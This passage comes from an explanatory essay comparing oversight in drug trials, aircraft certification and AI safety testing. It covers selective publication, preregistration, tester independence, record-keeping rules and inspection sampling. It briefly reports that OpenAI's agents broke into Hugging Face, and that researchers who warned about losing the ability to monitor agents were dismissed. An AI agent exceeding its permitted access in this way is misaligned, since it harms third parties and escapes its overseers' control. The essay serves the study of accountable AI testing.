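Reporting had clearly improved but was still selective. Of the eight newer failed trials that journals did not report as failures, six remained unpublished. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in one article, which pooled their results and did not handle dropouts by the planned method. With that method, even the pooled result would not have been significant.

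Turner and colleagues think registration and the 2007 law played a major part in improving reporting, but they accept that it might have improved anyway. There had also been lawsuits and a good deal of bad publicity, particularly about antidepressants. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of trials suggests, because a company tends to treat all its trials of a drug alike, and all the unreported failures came from two of the four drugs. Enforcement is unlikely to have been the main cause, since by 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

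One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, shows why the number of trials matters even to a regulator that sees them all. The FDA approved it after it succeeded in two trials and failed in five, none of which appeared in a journal. The agency used to expect two good trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in any one trial, it will succeed in two out of two about once in 1,600 times, but in at least two out of seven about once in 83 times. Some of the failed vilazodone trials tested doses that the FDA did not go on to approve, so this is not a fair estimate of the odds for that drug. The FDA now expects, by default, one main trial with supporting evidence, which gives it more reason to ask how many others the company ran.

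### Whether sponsorship itself produces better results

The antidepressant studies show that companies' results reached the public in distorted form, but they do not compare company trials with anyone else's. Lundh and colleagues made that comparison in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers on drug and device studies. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, still listed this edition as current on its website in August 2026.

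Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though Cochrane rates that evidence as low in quality. Their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies. Only four papers addressed harms, and their combined estimate was compatible with sponsored studies being much more or much less favourable.

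The usual signs of a bad study do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most measures of quality and better on blinding, which means not telling patients and doctors who is receiving which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their data do not quite show this, because companies may be good at picking drugs to test.

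More recent figures have the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with full or partial industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with favourable results probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

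*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), by the economist Tamar Oostrom, compares trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Oostrom told Health Tech World, in *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, that removing this effect would cut the average advantage of the sponsor's drug by about half. Because the drugs are the same, a company's skill at picking good ones cannot explain the effect. This makes the study stronger evidence that the funding itself matters, although it covers only psychiatric drugs. Selective publication explains an important part of the effect, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

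### Results before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, requiring them to declare an outcome in advance should make successes rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

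Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones, so the contrast is striking, but anything else that changed around 2000 could also be the cause. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the possibility that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos had barely changed. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow conclusions about cause.

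Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half of these trials would have counted as successes, close to the share before 2000. This shows that earlier researchers would have had plenty of opportunity to switch outcomes, though it doesn't prove that they did. The government funded these trials, so the temptation is not confined to companies with a product to sell.

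Other studies of registration have conflicting results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a suspicious jump in the number of results from unregistered drug trials at the threshold for statistical significance. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which covers new cancer drugs, found registered trials just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug.

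Part of the explanation may be that many registrations contain too little detail. An entry such as "we will measure depression" leaves a researcher almost as free to adjust the analysis as having no entry at all. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in economics. They found that registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs that researchers had adjusted their analysis to get a significant result, but that registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer such signs.

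### Who sets the pass marks for AI

AI developers write their own safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer also chooses the tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold and interprets the results.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, is the most significant revision so far. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the new version drops this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

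Anthropic changed its policy openly, under a new version number, so anyone can compare the two texts, whereas a doctor reading one of the antidepressant articles had no way to see that its endpoint had been replaced. But the pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and the company has now said it would not pause in that situation. A pass mark that a developer can change by itself offers little protection against its conflict of interest.

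System cards have a related weakness, because readers can't tell what they omit. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a list of them. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the evaluations it planned or ran. If its system card reports 94% good results, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the company left out bad results, however long and careful the card is.

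### The developers' case for thresholds that can change

AI developers have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Engineers have long known how much load a wing must carry, but nobody has comparable evidence about which test scores indicate real danger. A threshold that seemed sensible two years ago may turn out to rest on the wrong measure, and keeping to it could delay a harmless model or, worse, let a dangerous one through. Tests also become less informative as models improve. And a company that could never change a threshold would have a strong incentive to make it vague.

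Another argument is that if one developer holds a model back while its rivals release theirs, the public may face the same dangers from a less careful company.

The first set of reasons supports changing thresholds, but not after the results are in. Drug companies can amend a protocol during a trial, as long as they date the change, explain it and make it before they know who received which treatment. An AI developer could follow a similar rule, revising thresholds for its next model whenever it liked but judging the present model by those in force when testing began. It should be free to make a threshold stricter at any time, even for the present model, because the conflict of interest favours looser ones.

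A developer may cite competition as a reason to release a dangerous model, but competition has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. A developer that accepts this argument can report that its model crossed the threshold and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Readers may disagree with the decision, but they would have an honest finding.

### What a registered AI test plan would contain

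*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models that borrows heavily from the FAA, includes an AI version of the certification basis. While the model was still in training, a regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would write a plan of experiments for each one. The developer would run the experiments afterwards.

Fixing pass marks in advance is a weaker safeguard when a developer has tested its model throughout training, because it would already have a good idea of which requirements the model could meet. Drug companies deal with a similar problem by separating early trials, which help them decide what to test, from the later trials that count towards approval. An AI developer could test freely during training and then register a plan for a final round, ideally with questions it had not used before.

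For each dangerous ability, the plan would need to state:

- the claim under test and its pass mark, for example that beginners with the model's help complete no more steps of a laboratory task than beginners with a search engine
- the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model) and the tools and instructions that testers will give it
- the primary measure, the number of attempts, and what happens to attempts that crash or end in a refusal
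- every test in the final round, and how the developer will combine the results
- what the developer will do if the model fails

The rule for combining results matters because a safe model can also fail by chance. If each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to block release, a safe model will be blocked 65% of the time. The developer could then reasonably dismiss any failure as a false alarm. It might be better for an alarm to trigger a second, larger test whose size and pass mark are already in the plan.

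The number of attempts matters even more, because a small or careless test makes it easier for an AI developer to show that its model can't do something dangerous. In most drug trials, the company has to show that its product does something, so a small or careless trial usually hurts its case. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all ten attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 tests. If the model fails in all 100 of 100 attempts, the corresponding success rate is only about 3%. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of effort, including how long skilled people will spend trying to get the model to succeed.

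Registering a plan also locks in any bad choices it contains. Rodwin, in *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy*, cites cases in which doctors working for a drug company gave patients the competing drug incorrectly to make the company's own drug look better. A company could write a comparison like that into a protocol and follow it exactly. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the plan and be able to object before testing starts, as the FDA does with a protocol.

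A plan also should not discourage people from looking for dangers it does not mention. The cancer drug olaparib met the main goal of one of its trials, but the FDA's review raised concerns that it might harm patients without a particular genetic variation, and the agency limited its approval to patients who had it. The published article had not indicated this possible harm, as Craven (2025) reports in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*. Testers who find a danger outside the plan should report it and state that the plan did not cover it. Good results from outside the plan deserve more suspicion, since the developer had a reason to look for them.

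Publishing the whole plan before testing could defeat its purpose, because the questions might end up in a model's training data and some would be dangerous to make public. The developer could instead deposit the plan with an outside body, which would record the date and keep the sensitive parts sealed. When the model came out, that body would check the system card against the plan and publish a list of any tests with missing results. This need not take long, even for a company that releases a model every few weeks, because it could reuse most of its previous plan.

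## Protecting the people who run the tests from their employer's interests

Even a good test plan depends on the people who carry it out. The person who decides that a reading was faulty, or that a result is good enough to sign off, usually works for the company whose product is awaiting approval. Regulators can protect that person's judgement by requiring disclosure of any financial interest, separating the testing job from jobs that conflict with it, guaranteeing a safe way to reach the regulator, or removing the interest altogether.

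### Two jobs and one salary

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes the double role of the members of Boeing's ODA unit. When they make findings for the FAA, the law treats them as distinct from the company and requires them to act independently of it. They may spend the rest of the week on ordinary company work, under a manager with a schedule to meet. Federal rules require the company to prevent conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their work for the FAA.

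Richard Kucera, who led a division of GE Aviation's ODA unit, inspected the GE9X, a new engine for the Boeing 777X, on the FAA's behalf and found 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve. He told Senate staff that his supervisor then threatened to dismiss him for endangering the schedule. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the "coaching plan" that followed. As Kucera read it, the plan made him responsible for the condition of the engines he inspected. His managers also wanted him to take charge of getting another engine through its inspections on schedule, so he would have had to record his own failure if that engine failed.

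Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, told the committee that he was removed from the 787 programme and given poor evaluations after he reported that suppliers' parts did not meet requirements. The FAA later confirmed a complaint he made in 2014 about suppliers, which supports his technical judgement but doesn't establish why Boeing moved him. The committee heard from seven whistleblowers in all, and people with a grievance are the most likely to come forward, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common such treatment is.

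### How many people felt pressure at Boeing

Boeing surveyed its own unit members about pressure in November 2016, late in the certification of the 737 MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of the more than 520 who answered believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

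The Wall Street Journal's article on the survey, which a pilots' forum reposted as *From WSJ*, reports that 29% were "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure". More than 80% nevertheless had confidence in the procedures for dealing with such pressure.

These figures are hard to interpret because the word "potential" could cover anything from a threat to an impatient email. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered several airliners, so it doesn't measure pressure on the MAX alone. People under pressure may also have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, roughly a third of them replied, and about one member in seven had felt pressure even if nobody else had.

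Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers on how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up. These measures are reasonable, but knowing how to report a manager doesn't help an employee who expects to suffer for doing so.

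In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included such pressure. That summer the FAA looked into the unit again, and the Senate committee reports that 35% of respondents voiced concerns about undue influence. This is much more limited evidence than the 2016 survey, because the FAA interviewed only 32 people out of about 1,400, as Aviación al Día (2021) reported, so the 35% represents 11 people.

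Boeing also surveyed its unit members in 2019, and 60% responded, a high rate for such a survey. But the company did not release the full results, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

### What a ban on interference can reach

The 2020 aircraft certification act bans supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with unit members. The ban covers threats and harassment meant to influence a finding, as well as assigning company duties that conflict with one. A supervisor who breaks the rule can face a civil penalty. The act also extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers, and told the FAA to assign safety advisers who deal directly with unit members. In September 2022 the FAA added a policy on how companies must handle allegations of interference, including reporting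 them to the agency.

Boeing itself opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, moved administration of the unit away from design engineers and business units in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022.

To assess how well these measures worked, the expert panel of February 2024 read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, especially through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some unit members said their assignments had changed, without their asking, after they raised concerns. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice, despite the new organisation chart. A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced pay and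 promotion, also took part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA.

A ban on interference works reasonably well against an emailed threat, but much less well against a disappointing raise, which a manager can justify in many ways. A unit member who expects such a raise may give in without being asked. To prevent this, someone with no responsibility for the schedule has to set the member's pay.

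Access to the regulator had also proved less safe than it appeared. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous, and they often did not learn what happened to their reports. Managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command. FAA staff told the FAA panel that Boeing had sometimes agreed with FAA managers to overrule both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. Protecting the person who made a finding achieves little if the company can get the finding reversed this way.

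The ban also made some engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with unit members at all, and led some people to see ordinary technical arguments as interference. Such a rule needs to let engineers tell testers that a test is wrong.

The panel could not determine how well Boeing's measures had worked, because Boeing supplied no metrics when asked. It did find from Boeing's report to shareholders that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The bonuses of the managers who were supposed to stop pressuring testers therefore still depended mostly on other things.

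### Disclosure by the doctors who run drug trials

Drug regulation deals with a different group of people. The investigators in a drug trial, usually doctors at hospitals and universities, treat the patients and record what happens to them. Since 1999, the FDA's rule on financial disclosure, 21 CFR Part 54, has required the company applying for approval to report certain interests that these doctors hold in the product or its sponsor:

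- payment that depends on the result of the trial
- a patent or other property right in the product
- more than $50,000 of shares in a publicly traded sponsor, or any ownership stake in a private one
- more than $25,000 in other payments, such as consulting fees, beyond the cost of running the trial

The rule also covers interests held by an investigator's spouse and dependent children. If there are no interests to report, the company certifies that there are none. A declared interest does not disqualify the investigator, but the FDA can respond to it by auditing the investigator's data, asking for a new analysis or another study, or refusing to rely on the trial.

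In January 2009 the health department's inspector general published a review of investigators' financial disclosures in applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Only 1% of investigators had disclosed an interest, but the true share may be higher, because 42% of the applications were missing some of the required financial information. The FDA had not documented any review of the information for 31% of the applications. In 20% of the applications that disclosed an interest, neither the agency nor the company had acted on it.

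Even perfect enforcement of disclosure rules would leave the financial interest in place. Disclosure helps only when readers know what to do differently as a result, such as checking the patients of a doctor with a financial interest more closely. It works best where the interest would otherwise be hidden. Part 54 therefore treats the sponsor's own employees separately, requiring the company to identify them but not to list their shareholdings, since everyone already knows they have a stake.

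### The committee that sees the results first

For large trials with serious outcomes, drug companies often use a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. Unlike the trial's staff and its sponsor, the committee knows which patients are receiving the drug. At set points it compares deaths and other harms between those patients and the others in the trial, then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

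In December 2006, the committee monitoring a Pfizer trial of about 15,000 heart patients counted 82 deaths among those taking the new drug torcetrapib with a statin and 51 among those taking the statin alone. It recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and dropped the drug. Without the committee's breakdown by treatment, Pfizer's own staff would have seen only 133 deaths among heart patients and could not have told that the drug was a problem.

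Members don't run the trial and are not supposed to hold a significant financial interest in its outcome. Keeping the sponsor blind to the results also makes it hard for managers to press for a more favorable reading of them, a protection that aviation lacks.

A committee also needs rules about when to act. If it tested for a benefit at the usual 5% threshold on five evenly spaced occasions, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. The trial's plan therefore normally sets a much stricter threshold for stopping early for benefit. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the concern is harm.

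The weakness is that the sponsor usually appoints the committee and can reject its advice. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, although the agency recommends committees more widely. Rejecting a committee's advice would still be risky for a drug company, since the FDA will later see the data and the committee's records.

### AI testers with shares in the company

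Employees who test AI models often hold shares, or rights to shares, in the company that makes them. If a tester has $2 million in shares and a finding postpones a release, reducing their value by 2%, the tester loses $40,000. Colleagues and managers stand to lose money too, so this can matter even if the tester isn't greedy.

Owning shares also gives testers a reason to prevent a disaster. The MAX crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a shareholder who had foreseen this would have wanted stricter testing. But pressure to deliver on schedule can outweigh that reason, because a delay is almost certain to lose money this quarter, while an accident is unlikely and may happen after the tester has sold the shares. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the company's leaders before both crashes that the pace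 of production was endangering safety, and the House Transportation Committee found that they failed to respond adequately. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to the crashes.

Disclosure would add little here, for the same reason that Part 54 exempts a sponsor's employees. Removing the stake is more promising. An AI developer could pay the few people who sign its most serious findings, such as the one on biological weapons, in cash instead of shares. Their salaries would have to be higher to make up for the lost shares, or the job would go to whoever had the fewest alternatives. A company that spends billions on computing should be able to afford this for a handful of people. Shares they already own are harder to deal with, but the company could buy them back at a price fixed before testing begins.

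Release dates are the more immediate source of pressure. In an internal memo that WIRED quoted in 2026, OpenAI said it was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". The same reorganisation put OpenAI's interim head of safety systems under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. This may give safety staff more influence while a model is still in training, but it also means an executive with research to deliver supervises the people who might delay it. Boeing tried to move away from this kind of arrangement in 2021.

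Teams can also lose their independence without anyone being dismissed. TNW lists three OpenAI safety teams that were dissolved or stopped being separate teams between May 2024 and February 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided a fourth, the Preparedness team, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety.

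Fully separating testing from development would be difficult in AI, because the people who find a fault often help fix it, and much useful testing happens that way. An AI developer can still separate the final round of testing. Whoever signs the results of that round should not have helped train the model's safeguards, should have no target tied to the release date, and should have their pay set by someone outside the group that wants the release.

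### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records of the incident.

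Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the only reason the company gave for dismissing him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denied leaking it and called the firing "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

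OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of October 9, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and that it agreed with the researchers that being able to monitor its models is important.

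Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right. The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct, since a researcher may give an evaluator information that he considers necessary background and his employer considers secret. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets and may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But the remaining staff cannot see the evidence either. If they conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous, they will say less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

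In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former employees from those agreements.

A written rule could have prevented some of the present uncertainty by listing what staff may tell an outside evaluator without asking, what needs permission, and who gives it. If the company still wanted to dismiss someone who worked with the evaluator, a person outside the company could examine the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supported the stated reason.

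### What the whistleblower laws cover

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees of AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include many testers. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects employees who report that the developer has broken the act, for example by departing from its own published safety framework.

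If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. Boeing's experience with Speak Up suggests that the updates matter and that employees may still not trust the anonymity.

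The protection is narrower than in aviation, where an employee can report a suspected violation of any FAA safety standard without having to show that it might lead to a catastrophe. To be protected, an AI tester who thinks a test was too short to reveal anything would have to connect the short test to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The act's list of recipients also leaves out METR and other private evaluators, so talking to one apparently would not count as a protected report.

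The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and allows them to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone working in San Francisco for an American company.

An AI developer could close part of this gap without waiting for a new law. It could use its employment contracts to let staff report safety concerns to the outside evaluator, with the same protection as for a report to the attorney general. The evaluator would have to agree to keep the company's secrets, as the expert panel did when it signed non-disclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA.

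## Keeping test records that an inspector can check

Protecting testers from their managers doesn't help if the testers make up their results. A regulator who didn't watch the tests has to rely on records, which are useful only if someone can trace a number in the final report back to the person or instrument that produced it. American regulators learned this from a laboratory that had tested thousands of products.

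### The rat studies at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. By the 1970s it was running more than a third of the toxicity tests done in private American laboratories.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a veterinarian at the FDA, investigated IBT's 22-month rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen because the results seemed unrealistic to him. In the raw data he kept finding the code "TBD/TDA", which turned out to mean that a dead animal's body had badly decomposed. *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Health and Scientific Research, 1977) contains the FDA's account of the inspection. Original records were missing, some rats could not be identified with certainty, and the laboratory had not followed its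 protocol. It had also not told naproxen's maker, Syntex, about all the tumours it saw, so Syntex could not report them to the FDA.

Conditions in another part of the laboratory help explain the missing data. Schneider's *Faking It* describes an animal room called the "Swamp", where a faulty watering system sprayed the cages with a cold mist. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that he had watched a manager invent body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals.

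Government auditors eventually rejected 618 of 867 IBT studies, or 71%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides, reported in 1983 that only 16% of IBT's results were valid. Both figures count careless studies as well as fraudulent ones, and the EPA presumed a study invalid if the pesticide's maker had chosen not to audit it. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

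The discovery came too late to keep the products off the market. The FDA had approved naproxen in March 1976, three months before its inspectors examined the rat study, apparently the only long-term cancer study of the drug. Syntex's figures in the hearing record add up to about 116 million tablets distributed between June 1976 and February 1977. Naproxen is still sold today, so patients were probably lucky, but nobody could have known that at the time.

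IBT's clients were sometimes complicit. Documents from later lawsuits show that in 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft report that called one of the company's chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". He asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed.

### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

The FDA proposed rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1976, and they took effect in June 1979 (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026, *35 Years of GLP in Germany*). The IBT case was the most notorious reason for the rules, but inspectors also found serious misconduct at the drug company G.D. Searle. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* reports that inspectors found other laboratories that had changed raw data to fit the final report, or had used blood results from other studies as a control group. The EPA proposed similar rules after the allegations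 against IBT and issued them in 1983 (EPA, 1983).

The FDA's rules require every study to have one named study director, a scientist who is responsible for all of it, from the protocol to the final report. This makes it harder for a laboratory to claim that no one in particular was responsible for a bad result.

A separate quality assurance unit inspects the study while it is under way and compares the final report with the raw data. Its members may work for the same laboratory, but they may not help run the study they inspect. They report problems to the study director and management, and they sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections.

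Raw data means the first record of an observation, such as a rat's weight in a notebook or a reading from an instrument. Staff must record it promptly, then sign and date it. Anyone who corrects an entry has to leave the original legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. The laboratory then archives the records, and in Germany it must keep them for 15 years.

These rules would have made IBT's fraud harder to carry out. A manager who wanted to invent a weight for a rat that nobody had weighed that week would have had to forge a dated and signed entry, and the quality unit might have noticed that the rat was already dead. A determined group could still falsify records, but more people would have to lie.

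GLP was meant to make fraud less likely in contract laboratories by setting standards for record-keeping, as Myers, vom Saal and colleagues point out in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009). ENSSER, a network of scientists that campaigns for more independent testing, objects that GLP does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. That is true, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of a study with too few rats. The rules also do little about the kind of change Monsanto asked for. They require a signed amendment to correct a finished report, but a client can still ask for milder wording in a draft.

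### How often inspectors come

German laboratories in the GLP programme can expect an inspection about every three years, and authorities there have carried out 1,968 inspections since 1990, according to Schmidtsdorff and Strüh. In the US, the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. At that rate, an average laboratory would be inspected once every 18 to 27 years.

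The laboratory may also know about an inspection in advance. In *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update*, Armstead (2026) advises laboratories preparing for an EPA inspection to notify the sponsors of the studies to be audited, collect all the raw data and hold a rehearsal. An announced visit can still expose missing records, because months of consistent data are difficult to invent at short notice, but it is less likely to show how people work on an ordinary day.

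### Records in drug trials

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) applies similar principles to trials on people, where the records may be spread across hundreds of hospitals and clinics. Doctors keep source records, such as medical charts, laboratory results and signed consent forms, and copy the data the sponsor needs into forms. The sponsor's monitors compare these forms with the source records, or look for odd patterns in the data from all the sites.

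Regulators and industry groups adopted E6(R3), the third version of the international GCP guideline, in January 2025, and the FDA published it as guidance in September. It advises sponsors to concentrate on the data that matter most to patients' safety and the trial's conclusions, instead of checking every entry equally closely. A new section on managing data covers audit trails, which are computer logs of who changed an entry and when. Concentrating on some data seems sensible, but it means a sponsor can choose which data nobody checks closely.

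FDA inspectors visit some trial sites to compare the source records with the data the sponsor submitted, check that the patients existed and gave consent, and account for the drug supply. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites in the previous few years. Before it approved Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine in August 2021, the agency inspected 9 of the main trial's 153 sites, or about 6%.

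#### The safety study of Ketek

In 2001 the FDA wanted more evidence about the safety of Ketek, an antibiotic suspected of harming the liver. Its maker, Aventis, recruited more than 1,800 doctors, who enrolled about 24,000 patients. The doctor who enrolled the most, over 400, ran a weight-loss clinic in Alabama and received $400 for each patient. FDA inspectors found that she had fabricated data, and they found serious violations at other sites that had enrolled many patients. The Alabama doctor later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison.

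A monitor from the contract research organisation had visited the clinic before the FDA did and reported warning signs. Aventis looked into them and did not conclude that there was fraud. The company later said it had not known the data were false when it submitted them.

The FDA then made poor use of its own inspections. In January 2003 it presented the study to an advisory committee without telling the members about the false data, and the committee recommended approval. The agency approved Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence, mainly safety reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. After reports of liver failure, the agency withdrew two of the three approved uses in 2007.

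### What nine visits can find

Suppose that 5 of a trial's 153 sites hold false data and the FDA picks 9 sites at random. The chance that it visits none of the five is

(144/153) × (143/152) × (142/151) × (141/150) × (140/149) ≈ 0.74.

Each fraction is the chance that another bad site goes unvisited, given that the previous ones did. The inspectors therefore have about a 26% chance of visiting at least one bad site. To raise this to 95%, they would have to visit 69 sites, almost half of them. If an inspector at a bad site has only a 50% chance of noticing the false data, the chance that nine visits expose any fraud falls to about 14%.

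Random visits are much better at finding a widespread problem than a rare one. If half of the sites held false data, nine visits would almost certainly reach at least one of them. A single inspection could reveal so much at IBT because careless or false records affected a large share of the work.

#### Choosing sites by their data

Inspectors are more likely to find bad sites if they visit those with suspicious data. Suppose that an analysis narrows the 153 sites to 30, including 4 of the 5 bad ones. Nine random visits among those 30 would have about a 78% chance of reaching a bad site, three times the chance with nine random visits among all 153. The signs can be simple, such as blood pressures that vary too little or a clinic that enrols patients unusually fast. In the Ketek study, a random visit had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the Alabama clinic, but ranking the sites by enrolment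 would have put it first.

Targeted inspection also worked at Palamur, a testing laboratory in India. In May 2023 an EPA reviewer suspected that two of its studies contained falsified data, and the agency asked for an inspection covering 58 studies. Two months later, Indian inspectors confirmed that the laboratory had falsified data in most of them. The oldest study dated from January 2020, so the laboratory may have been falsifying data for more than three years.

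A regulator should still make some visits at random, because a company that knows which patterns trigger an inspection can learn to avoid them. Random visits also give the regulator a rough idea of how much its targeted inspections miss.

#### Tips from the inside

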